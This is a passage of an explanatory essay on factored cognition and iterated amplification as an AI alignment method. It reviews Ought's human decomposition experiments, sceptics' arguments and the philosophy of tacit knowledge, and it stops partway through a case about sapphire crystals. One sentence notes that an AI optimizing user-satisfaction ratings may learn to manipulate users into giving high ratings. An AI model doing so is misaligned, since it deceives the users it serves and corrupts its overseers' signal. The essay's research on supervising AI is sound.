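# Factored cognition and the tacit knowledge of a single lifelong learner

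## How amplification works, and the kind of learner that puts it in doubt

Factored cognition is a proposal for answering hard questions by splitting them into small, mostly self-contained pieces and giving each one to a separate worker. A worker, which may be a person or one running instance of an AI model, sees only a narrow context consisting of its own question, perhaps some notes or documents, and the answers that earlier workers gave. Ought, a research organisation, began publishing on the idea in 2018, and its project page *Factored Cognition* describes the contributors as agents "who don't know the big picture".

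The proposal matters in AI safety mainly because Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, built a training scheme on it. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* gave the scheme its usual name, often shortened to IDA. The scheme lets a person train an AI system on tasks too large for that person to perform or judge alone. Cotra describes the hope as a system that stays aligned with its user's interests without losing performance.

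One doubt about the scheme is whether it can replace an expert. Someone who has planned a city's transport for thirty years has an understanding of the city that shapes every judgement she makes, and she has written down very little of it. The scheme instead uses many workers who each spend a few minutes on the task and leave. Whether they can do her job depends on what each of them already knows at the start and what they can pass on to one another.

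### The training loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, write H for the human expert and X for the model in training. One turn of their loop goes like this:

1. H takes a question Q and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H then asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer A to the original question.
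4. The trainers collect many such pairs of Q and A, and train X to produce A directly when it meets Q.
5. The loop starts again, with copies of the improved X answering the subquestions.

Amplification is the part in which H works with the copies (steps 1 to 3). It makes an overseer, the person who trains or judges the model, more capable than they would be alone. Distillation is step 4, which trains one model to quickly give the answers that H and the copies reached slowly. If X_n is the model after n turns, training pushes X_(n+1) towards Amplify^H(X_n), the composite of H and several copies of X_n. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) likewise defines Amp(M) as a human answering a question with access to model M, and imitative amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

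At the start X answers at random and is no help to H. But H can answer some questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then manage slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X to answer, X learns to answer the harder ones too, and so on. At each point H and X together are a little better than X alone, and X learns to match their combined answers.

The procedure resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in which a slow search found better moves than the network could alone and the network then learned to play them without searching. Unlike Go, where the rules determine who wins, IDA has no external score. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H splits the question and weighs the replies.

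A small case shows the mechanics. Christiano and colleagues discuss a comparison of two designs for a public transit system, and a cut-down version with invented figures might look like this:

- Should the city build the tram or the bus lanes?
  - How do the costs compare?
    - What would the tram cost, going by similar projects? (400 million)
    - What would the bus lanes cost, going by similar projects? (100 million)
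  - How does the use compare?
    - How many trips a day would the tram carry? (30,000)
    - How many trips a day would the bus lanes carry? (24,000)

The worker who estimates the tram's cost looks up similar lines, adjusts for this route and reports one number. This worker is told nothing about passengers. The worker one level up receives two numbers and reports that the tram costs 300 million more. Another reports that it carries 6,000 more trips a day. The person at the top must then decide whether an extra daily trip is worth 50,000. That is a value judgement, and Christiano and colleagues hope that X learns such judgements along with the skill.

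Over successive turns of the loop, X first learns to answer the four bottom questions, then to compare the costs in one step, then to answer the top question directly. X then no longer needs the tree, which served to produce training data, and may treat the problem as a whole. An objection to IDA therefore has to argue that the tree cannot produce the right answers for the model to learn from, not just that good thinking is holistic.

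### HCH and the factored cognition hypothesis

Ought asks its readers to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question and being able to delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also get 15 minutes each. That comes to about 25 hours of thought. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, the total passes 2,500 hours, which is more than a working year. Another level brings it past 250,000 hours, which is longer than anyone's career, although neither the reader nor any copy spends more than 15 minutes on the problem.

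Repeating this without limit gives HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In Christiano's definition, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who is consulting another copy, and so on without end. Nobody can build HCH, but it serves as an ideal that IDA might approximate, and as a precise stand-in for the vague notion of what a person would conclude after reflecting for as long as they liked. A stronger version also lets the copies write to one another and to a shared memory.

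The factored cognition hypothesis states, informally, that a person can accomplish any task by repeatedly splitting it until each piece is small enough for a person to do. This could mean only that a good decomposition exists for every question, or also that the workers can find it. HCH needs them to find it, which is hard for people new to a field. A business owner with no legal training may be unable to draft a sound contract or even say which questions a lawyer would ask first. After a year of study she could do both, because study improves how she divides up the subject as well as her answers. The hope behind IDA is that a huge team of untrained copies could together match the trained person, even if the team doesn't think the way she does.

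When parts of a task depend on one another, their interaction also needs a question of its own. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the company's announcement of the paper, splits the problem of defending a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. This is sensible, and it works as long as the person splitting the task knows that there is an interaction to ask about.

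Christiano and colleagues rely on a weaker assumption than the full hypothesis, namely that a human can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. They point out that companies and research teams outperform individuals in many fields, and that copies of a model are easier to manage than employees because they have no conflicting interests and can work one after another when a job can't be done in parallel. The collaboration can be inefficient, since X has something to learn even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one. That seems right for a single iteration. But a gain in one iteration doesn't guarantee a gain in the next, and the dispute over lifelong learners is about when the gains stop.

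### Why anyone wanted short pieces

Advocates of splitting work this finely knew it was slow and clumsy. They accepted this because a trainer can record ten minutes of a person's work, train a model to imitate it and have somebody check the steps, which nobody can do with ten years of work. Ought argues that training a machine to think requires examples of thinking, and says the only concrete way it knows to get them is to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. A model can imitate those actions, and running the model many times then provides the scale.

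Predicting what a person would say is also safer when they think for only a short time. In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on AI systems that choose whatever action their overseer would rate highest, Christiano worries about defining a good action by what the overseer would say after thinking for a very long time. That much thinking might change the overseer's priorities or lead them to a strange conviction about the world. What someone would say after a few hours at a desk is closer to ordinary life and much easier to predict.

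The obvious alternative is to let the AI act and reward it for good results. For a transit system, Christiano and colleagues estimate that the results take about ten years to arrive. Trainers who can't wait use a quicker measure, such as reported user satisfaction, but an AI that optimizes hard for that measure may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* argues that when outcomes take years to appear and are hard to interpret even then, people have to judge the process behind an answer and the arguments for and against it. Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer* (2022) contrasts "process-based" systems, in which people supervise the individual steps of reasoning, with "outcome-based" ones, which learn from final results alone.

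Decomposition can therefore be used to get answers or to supervise a model, with the amplified human examining the model's work. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* includes a version of IDA in which Amp(M) inspects M at intervals during training. Decomposition could fail at one use and succeed at the other. For example, a question tree might be too weak to replace an expert but strong enough to catch her cheating.

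### The 2018 experiments

In the first, small tests of the loop, Christiano and colleagues used five algorithmic puzzles, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. A short piece of code stood in for H and split each puzzle. In the simplest task, the context was a shuffle σ of up to 64 items, and the question was where item x ends up after the shuffle is repeated many times. The code used the rule σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)), which splits the question of where x lands after 2k shuffles into two steps, first finding where x lands after k shuffles and then finding where an item starting from that position lands after k more.

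X learned all five tasks nearly as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using roughly twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting code per task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of labelled examples. Training also remained stable, though a model learning from an improved version of itself might have drifted into nonsense.

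Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, and Ought began trials with human participants the same year. The puzzles also could not test anything about accumulated experience, because every context was new and random. Each context contained all the relevant facts as short symbols, and the splitting code could look up any of them and get the right value. X also read the entire context at once, and only H had to work from fragments.

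### A learner that never starts over

The agent that causes trouble for this scheme works quite differently. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, describes it in his *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, and "brain-like" AGI would do it with learning methods similar to the brain's. Byrnes argues that the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning. Such a learner builds an internal world model, which it uses to predict and interpret what happens and to judge plans. A reward signal, which in people comes from innate drives like hunger and pain, shapes which plans it favours.

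Byrnes describes a world model that is enormous, unlabeled, and keeps changing for as long as the agent runs. As an example of what it holds, he gives the thousands of implicit, hard-to-describe habits that a charismatic salesperson uses. He raises this as an objection to people who expect to make such an AI safe by reading its internals, since a single entry may be hard to explain, there are millions of entries, and they change while someone is reading them. The same properties make it awkward to divide the agent's work among others, because an unlabeled model has no index for finding the part that a given worker needs.

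Byrnes holds that the cortex learns nearly everything from scratch. He names Steven Pinker and Joshua Tenenbaum among those who would strongly disagree, because they think evolution built in much of the structure. The doubt about IDA does not depend on Byrnes's claim. It requires only a persistent learner, meaning an agent that learns a great deal during its life, stores it in one connected model and is never reset. Human experts meet this definition whichever side is right about the cortex.

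Standard large language models do not keep learning once they are deployed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sums up their life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After the freeze, the weights (the numbers in the network that hold what it learned) stay fixed, and each conversation starts fresh. Several people at the leading companies expect this to change soon. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. In July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, by Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, observed that the field still largely treated the problem as one of managing context, which means choosing what to put in front of a model without changing the model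 itself. Today's systems are therefore much closer to Ought's quarter-hour assistants than to Byrnes's agent.

### What a fresh copy has and what it lacks

A tree of workers has tacit knowledge, the kind that its holder uses without having stated it and perhaps without being able to. A fresh copy is a worker that starts with no memory of the present task but keeps all of its background knowledge, meaning everything the original knew when it was copied. If the transport planner is copied this morning, each copy has her ability to spot a bad timetable, and none of them has to explain it to the others because they all have it already. A copy of a language model likewise keeps its sense of what a well-built program looks like, even if no one can say much about where that sense resides.

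The copy lacks later-acquired knowledge, which is whatever the original has learned since the copying, including anything it learned while working on the task. If the planner spends the next three years on one difficult line, and comes to know its engineers, its soil and the moods of the council, this morning's copies have none of that unless somebody tells them. (Making new copies at the end of the three years, complete with her memory, is a different proposal with difficulties of its own.)

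Distillation narrows the gap somewhat. Each turn of the loop trains the next model on the tree's answers, so what was new to the last set of copies is built into the next. But this training passes on only what the answers contain, so no amount of it will pass on the planner's feel for the council if that feel never showed up in an answer.

How much the gap matters depends on how much of a job rests on recent learning, which people disagree about. In the discussion under his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that language models handle concepts from their training data well but do badly with new ones, or with private software projects full of interlocking details that appear nowhere on the internet. A commenter replies that automating AI research might need little learning on the job, because the relevant fields have mature concepts that the models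 learned in training. Both could be right about different kinds of work. The copies may lack almost nothing for a task within well-documented fields, but the planner's three years on one line are close to the worst case.

### The argument against decomposition

In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes writes that he has always been a sceptic of IDA and does not think any of its algorithms would work very well. He gives his reasons across several posts and comment threads. His argument about a lifelong learner's knowledge can be summarized as three premises and a conclusion.

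1. Hard questions draw on knowledge gained over long experience. This holds for building a company over many years, Byrnes's own example of what current AI cannot do unaided. It does not hold for a shortest-path puzzle, which is hard only because it is big. The knowledge at issue must also be later-acquired, since the copies share everything older.

2. That knowledge cannot pass through workers' messages. The holder may be unable to state it. Or she could state any part of it on request but cannot select in advance the part that some worker will turn out to need. Or she sends the right part and the worker cannot absorb it on arrival, because understanding it would take weeks of study. Any one of these obstacles is enough to block a given piece of knowledge, but the argument needs them to block most of what matters.

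3. Without that knowledge, the tree does worse than the single learner. This assumes that the workers can't make up the loss by sheer labour. A million of them with access to the city's records might rediscover much of what the planner picked up by living there, provided that the records exist and somebody thinks to ask.

4. So decomposition fails for such a learner. If the purpose is to get answers as good as hers, the conclusion follows from the premises. If the purpose is to supervise her, it does not follow yet, because a checker can know less than the person whose work it checks. It would take a further premise, that her knowledge is also necessary for telling her good work from her bad.

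## What happened when Ought gave people small pieces of a task

Ought's experiments gave participants a maths puzzle or a page of text. The later-acquired knowledge they had to pass on was what they had worked out about it in the past few minutes, rather than thirty years of experience. The experiments are therefore a fairly gentle test of the second premise, that such knowledge cannot pass through workers' messages.

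By July 2018, Ought had tried only informal sessions in which one person wrote a whole question tree. That person knew the original question while answering every subquestion, so the sessions could not show how much harder the work gets when workers are isolated from one another. Ought ran experiments with many participants over the next eighteen months.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Relay ran from September to November 2018. Ben Goldhaber led it, and Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 amplification paper, suggested the idea. Players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need some mathematical insight and then a working program. One simple problem is to count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of two or more positive integers.

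The first player saw only the problem. After ten minutes that player left, and the next one took over a shared document of notes and a shared code editor. The chain ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the Project Euler site checks automatically. Nobody had to build a question tree, and every player could read everything earlier players had left. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem, so a newcomer could rarely understand and finish it in a single ten-minute turn. Most had to rely on subtasks that earlier players had set up.

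Altogether 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people, and they solved four in 48 hours of work.

Only four of the forty problems were solved, but 48 hours allowed only about 288 turns, or seven per problem. The average problem got a little over an hour, roughly what a single player would have needed. Many of the 36 failures might have occurred even if nothing had been lost in handing work from one person to the next. Ought (2018) also acknowledged in its end-of-year update that some volunteers couldn't have solved such problems alone, so it is hard to blame the failures on splitting the work.

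The players were also new to relay work. Ought found that people needed several attempts before they learned to make a small contribution and leave things in good order, instead of trying to make as much progress as possible. The 103 players took 288 turns in total, and a minority did much of the work, so most left before they had that practice.

Goldhaber and his co-author Owain Evans claim only that relay is probably less efficient than solo work for inexperienced players on these problems. They had not timed comparable people on the same problems both ways. A good comparison would also include people who work alone in ten-minute sessions, days apart, with only their own notes. One player said that taking over a chain felt much like returning to their own project after a break. If so, part of the loss comes from the interruption rather than the change of person.

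A shortage of time can't explain why the longest chain failed, though. The problem, Pandigital Step Numbers, was to count the numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. Forty-one players spent nearly seven hours on it in all and made substantial progress. Their program tracked which digits a number had used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. A program with that error would reject 9876543210, for example, because it would never record the 9. The faulty line was still there when the last player left. Goldhaber and Evans think it probably contributed to the failure, since the code had grown too large for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes.

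The player who compared relay to resuming an old project also described the opposite case, where a chain came with ten pages of notes on everything people had tried but no clear next step. A few times, reading the problem and the notes took the whole turn. This player made the most progress when someone had stated a self-contained job. For example, one problem needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what it is for.

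The two cases required different kinds of knowledge. Every player already knew what a prime was and how to write a function, so one sentence was enough to request a primality test. To find the bug, a player had to understand both the problem and how this program approached it, which was knowledge that players along the chain had built up as they worked. So the trouble can start when knowledge gained during the work is only a few hours old.

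Players found ways to reduce the reading. They labeled their contributions in square brackets and struck out material that successors could skip. When the notes on a problem about prime triples became a mess, several players spent their turns tidying them and writing out next actions. Ought also found it helpful when players restated the problem more simply for the next person, wrote tests for subproblems, and kept a task list that separated steps ready for work from steps still too vague. A test on one known number might have exposed the bug in the 41-person chain. But each player had only ten minutes, and this work used up some of that time. Ought did not think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies worked best.

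Some chains did accumulate progress. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on one another's work and reached the right answer. On another problem, players had an answer after thirteen turns that was off by about one part in a hundred million, which Project Euler still counts as wrong.

### Passing on results and passing on theories

Relay players handed over their code and an account of it in the notes. In an experiment published in 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues separated a product from an account of it. They wanted to know how technology improves over generations, and whether anyone has to understand it for that to happen.

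Their participants were French university students, arranged in chains of five. Each student had five tries at positioning four weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The next student saw the last two arrangements and the speed of each. In half of the 28 chains, students also wrote their successor a theory, in under 340 characters, about what made the wheel go faster.

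In the chains without theories, the wheel's average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour to 146, close to the maximum of roughly 154, but the students' understanding did not improve. When they had to predict which of two wheels was faster, the first students in the chains got 4.6 out of ten right on average and the last ones got 4.5.

Inheriting a theory made no noticeable difference to the wheel's speed, but it did change what the successors learned. The speed depends on how close the weights sit to the axle and where the centre of mass lies. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both. Students who inherited a theory about one factor mostly tried wheels that fitted it, so they saw little of the other factor and understood it less well than students with no theory. With just two factors, the better understanding of one made up for the worse understanding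 of the other, but Derex and his colleagues doubt that it would in a problem with many factors.

This counts somewhat against the second premise. Knowledge that no one could state still passed down the chain, because it was built into the arrangement of the weights. But students learned the speed almost immediately after each try, so they could tell a good inherited arrangement from a bad one without understanding either. Relay players had no comparable score for a half-finished program, and a transport planner waits years to find out how well a plan worked.

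### Question trees in Mosaic

Mosaic, Ought's other application, did enforce a question tree. Each participant saw one workspace at a time, with a question to answer or split further, and the software made sure subquestions were finished before the questions that depended on them. In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety group) and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace.

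A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the tree at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few in the time they had. Factored cognition seemed to Ought "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Ought was confident that these participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question, but it doubted that the sessions had reached the hard part of the problem.

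Some of the delay came from the rules. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting text instead of time, for instance to 400 characters in and 400 out. It also introduced "oracles", people with unlimited time and all the background information, who directly answered the branches that looked easy to split. This kept the trees small enough to finish. But a success with oracles depends on somebody having guessed correctly which branches were easy to split, since the oracles answered those branches without splitting them.

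Unlike most Relay players, the Mosaic participants knew what the research was for. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, said that the early experiments were small and used people familiar with amplification, and that larger ones would be necessary. That familiarity should have helped, but the participants still had a large overhead on a task where every relevant fact was on the page.

### From writing answers to judging them

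In March 2019 Ought stopped asking trees of people to produce answers and started asking them to judge experts' answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) calls the old method factored generation and the new one factored evaluation. A participant in factored generation might have to list all the nouns in a sentence, while one in factored evaluation has to decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to a question about the nouns.

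Ought had several reasons for the change. If experts can already answer a question, there is little point in rebuilding their ability out of small steps. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Interesting tasks had needed extremely large trees when people tried to generate the answers. And when a model can't copy a demonstration exactly, its trainer needs evaluation, not just generation, to tell better behaviour from worse.

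Ought conceded a good deal to the sceptics with the first of these reasons, because it no longer needed the tree to match the expert, only to show when she was wrong.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong one. The judge could ask them up to six questions before choosing. Each question went to another judge, who chose between two expert answers in the same way, and this continued until a judge decided without asking anything. The experts could argue as they liked but could not lie about quotations from the review or where they appeared in it.

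This did not work reliably. Ought had expected people to develop good questioning strategies as they tried to win, but mostly they didn't. Instead, they found tricks that suited album reviews and the rules of the game. Ought concluded that occasional sessions were not enough, that a few people would have to work on strategy intensively, and that a background in probability and logic helped. So splitting up questions well is a skill that people build through sustained work. This matters for a scheme that relies on copies who each stay for fifteen minutes, because the copies could inherit the skill only if the person had it before being copied.

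The trees grew too large here as well. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments and 42 subquestions over more than two months, and no judge reached an answer to the original question. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts agreed on a single branch to explore and conceded the rest. Ordinary mistakes were also a problem because one careless judge could let the malicious expert win, so Ought began giving the same subtask to several people and combining their answers.

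### One step of an argument per judge

The last of these experiments dropped the back-and-forth questioning. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had experts write a complete argument in advance and showed each judge a single step of it.

An Ought employee, acting as an expert, read a film review from critic Roger Ebert's site and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, true or not, from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations to undermine each step. One judge might see a subclaim with its quotations, and another might see the main claim and be told to assume that all the subclaims were true. Each judge gave a probability. At least four people judged every step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

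Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgements. It compared judges who saw the full two-level argument, one step at a time, with judges who saw only the claim and a few quotations, and with judges who saw only the claim. These are the results at the settings that worked best for each:

| What the judges had to go on | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All claims classified correctly |
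|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

With the two-level arguments, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, and rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. For supervision, accepting a false claim is a worse mistake than rejecting a true one, and Ought had deliberately favoured settings that avoided false acceptances.

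But Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. For the two-level arguments, the best rule in effect rejected a step whenever its most doubtful judge put the probability below about 23%. A rule that used the middle judgement and a threshold of 75% got only 55% of the claims right, and calling every claim false would have got 51% right. The judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the outcome depended heavily on how Ought combined their answers.

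Ought analyzed the errors under a rule that accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. In eight of the nine, judges overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread abroad despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political, that its reception was politically charged and that Ebert was excited to see it spread. None established that he was excited about the politics, and in fact he was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the gap, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review and none stated what the argument lacked.

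An obvious remedy for that failure is to let the second expert object in words. Other failures look harder to fix. To support a false claim that a film was about high-school activists, an expert quoted phrases describing the characters as "kids" and "brats". Anyone who had read the review would know they were immature adults, since one was a college graduate, but the clues were scattered through it and no 200-character quotation brought them together. A true claim could fail for a similar reason. In one review, Ebert's approval of a film showed in a paragraph about its heroine's bad days, but hardly any single sentence conveyed it.

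This is a very small example of entangled knowledge, whose parts are of little use separately. It came from a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, which the expert had read once. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases because more judges could discuss more of the nuances. That could be right, but the experiment offers little support for it. Ought could not show that two levels did better than one, even though some judges in the two-level version had more text to read and the experts had picked claims that suited a two-level argument. Amplification needs accuracy to rise with depth, and these trees averaged just over four steps, which is too few to tell whether it does.

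Ought did not go on to build the deeper trees. According to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, Ought wrapped up its work on factored evaluation at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters.

### The comparison with companies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that all this was predictable. He presented the argument as a deliberately one-sided rant and warned that his considered opinions were kinder. Anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people, he wrote, knows that humans are bad at splitting up cognitive problems. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. In his experience, most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but bureaucracies still perform badly because good coordination is scarce. He added that people don't know how to combine one person's needs with another person's expertise. A product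 designer who can also write code comes up with a much better product than a designer and an engineer who have to explain things to each other.

Wentworth also passed on a participant's account of Relay that is bleaker than the official one. The shared document was mostly useless, and players kept repeating each other's work until somebody, supposedly the same person most times, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. Wentworth heard this secondhand and remembered the turns as about five minutes long, when they were ten. He thought the account basically matched the official write-up, but Goldhaber and Evans describe chains that made cumulative progress and do not mention a lone solver. The story may be true of some chains, but it shouldn't carry much weight as a description of the experiment.

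The failure does little to settle who is right about larger trees, because both a critic of amplification and a more hopeful safety researcher, Rohin Shah, expected novices with ten minutes each to fail. Before anyone had played, Shah guessed that one hard problem would take more than fifty times as long in relay, and that on easier ones the fifth player might just work out the answer and ignore the first four. He would have been more optimistic about thirty-minute turns.

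Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, objected to the comparison with companies. Economists attribute most of the waste in organisations to people wanting different things. For instance, employees distort information to get credit, and suppliers hold out for better terms. Copies of one person would share the same goals, so much of this waste would disappear. Explaining things to one another would still take a lot of work, but an idealised tree has unlimited labour. Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, and argued only that Wentworth was more confident than his argument justified.

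Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of around twenty people who basically shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. Even people with good intentions need to find out how much of a burden a request puts on somebody else. Another contributor gave an example from a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely but still spent hours every week negotiating what each was allowed to do. They solved this by charging a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection that someone brought home. Wentworth added that a tree of well-meaning workers could still go wrong, because the most persuasive messages would travel furthest up whether or not they were correct.

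Wentworth was more willing to accept Shah's point that setting up a careful way of working together becomes more expensive for a company with each employee who has to learn it, whereas the designers of an AI system could train one model in it and copy the model. But he said that if the case for amplification depended on this difference, testing it on humans should be a high priority. Ought's work came closest to such a test, but its participants had hardly any time to develop a method together.

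Other commenters defended the record of companies. One noted that nearly all the startups funded by Y Combinator that had sold or gone public for over $100 million had more than a hundred employees. Wentworth suspected that success leads to hiring more than hiring leads to success, and mentioned Instagram, which he recalled having 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. Another commenter guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. By that estimate, a hundred people would do the work of ten, which is poor value for an employer but might be acceptable for a tree of copies that are inexpensive to run.

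The comparison with companies is weaker for both sides because employees spend months learning how a company works and then keep that knowledge for years. One contributor who had worked on hardware projects said that ten engineers can design a better device than any one of them, but only if they constantly explain things to each other until their understandings overlap. On one project he read specifications for both lasers and chips, because the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes a change to the algorithm. He said the project would collapse if the ten engineers were replaced by a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time. Successful companies are therefore evidence that people can divide up work when they stay and keep learning, but not that people who leave after ten minutes can do the same.

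Wentworth agreed that some work divides well, such as production lines and competitive markets, and said he would be a lot more optimistic about mathematics than about anything involving the real world. (Relay's puzzles were mathematical, though the bug that 41 people failed to resolve was in the code.) He claimed that AI alignment contains many subproblems, and that a single one people cannot split would be enough to make the plan fail. The production line is a less encouraging example than it looks, because engineers who understood the whole product decided where to divide the job. In HCH, the workers have to make those decisions themselves.

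## What makes knowledge tacit, and which kinds can be handed over

Relay players could have written down what they knew if they had had enough time and known what to write. An expert's knowledge may be harder to pass on because she can't put it into words at all. If that were true of most of what she knows, the second premise would hold however well the workers organised themselves. But people leave knowledge unsaid for different reasons, and they can put some of it into words once someone asks the right question.

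### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known argument that skill is more than a stock of facts. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he separated knowing that something is so, such as that a bishop moves diagonally, from knowing how to do something, such as play chess well. He rejected the view that a person acts intelligently by first considering a rule and then applying it, because people can also consider rules well or badly. A chess player has to pick a rule that suits the position. If picking well meant consulting a further rule, the player would need another rule to pick that one, and so on, so nobody could ever begin. Philosophers still disagree about how to reconstruct this argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*.

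Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made a similar point: "we can know more than we can tell." For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd of a thousand but can't say how they do it. Polanyi added that the police had found a partial way around this. They showed a witness a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, and the witness chose the closest matches. The witness still couldn't say how they matched a remembered nose to a picture, but the police needed only the choices. This is encouraging for question trees, because a series of small questions drew out something the witness could not have described, but only someone who had seen the face could answer them.

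In *Knowing How* (2001), Stanley and Williamson argued against Ryle that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, someone who knows how to swim knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for them to swim. They point out that "know how to" works grammatically like "know where to" and "know when to", which are plainly about facts. They also deny that people must think of a fact to use it. Somebody leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, usually without thinking about it. This example may not count against Ryle, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains that he was writing about the act of considering a proposition.

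The account has an obvious difficulty. A swimming instructor can point at a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes it and still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that the beginner must also grasp the fact "under a practical mode of presentation", which roughly means thinking of the movement in the way that guides someone doing it. The main objection is that nobody has made this notion clear, and it looks a lot like the ability Ryle was talking about. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, concluded that Stanley and Williamson had given no reason to take their proposal seriously. The dispute continues, and Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, describes their account as highly contested.

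Factored cognition depends on how much a message has to add for a reader who is already competent, which varies from case to case. It doesn't depend on whether Ryle or his opponents are right. Even if knowing how to swim is knowledge of a fact, a beginner who has been told the fact still needs lessons. And even if Ryle is right, he has shown only that instructions must eventually rely on abilities the reader already has, and fresh copies of an expert have a great many of those.

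### A laser that nobody could build from the literature

The sociologist Harry Collins studied readers of this sort in *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in early 1970, and by the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. All seven employed physicists experienced in laboratory work, and success was easy to recognise because the laser either worked or didn't.

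Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning people who had a laser running. In four of the twelve transfers he traced, somebody went to work at another laboratory for a while. Who explained it also mattered. Two people described trying and failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

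Secrecy was part of the reason. One of the Canadians told Collins that a published article always proves the work was done but never gives enough detail for anyone else to do it. Another physicist said he told visitors the truth, but not the whole truth.

In other cases the builders themselves didn't know what made their laser work. One said he had four conflicting theories about it. Another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant.

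The source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Another British laboratory cut the shapes roughly from templates and filed them down, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to one another. The missing knowledge, that a rough shape is good enough, was very easy to state.

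Collins says that he probably picked a field that suited his argument unusually well, because it was new and the physicists had not learned its tricks as students. He also doesn't claim that a laboratory could never manage without contact. One British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser. This bears on the third premise because it suggests that capable people can sometimes work out an expert's unstated knowledge for themselves.

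### What the Russian visitor added

The second case took far longer. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals keep vibrating for a very long time. Physicists measure this with a quality factor, Q, which is higher when the vibration dies away more slowly. The group reported values up to 400 million. Teams building gravitational-wave detectors wanted a material like this for their mirrors, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above 100 million in sapphire.

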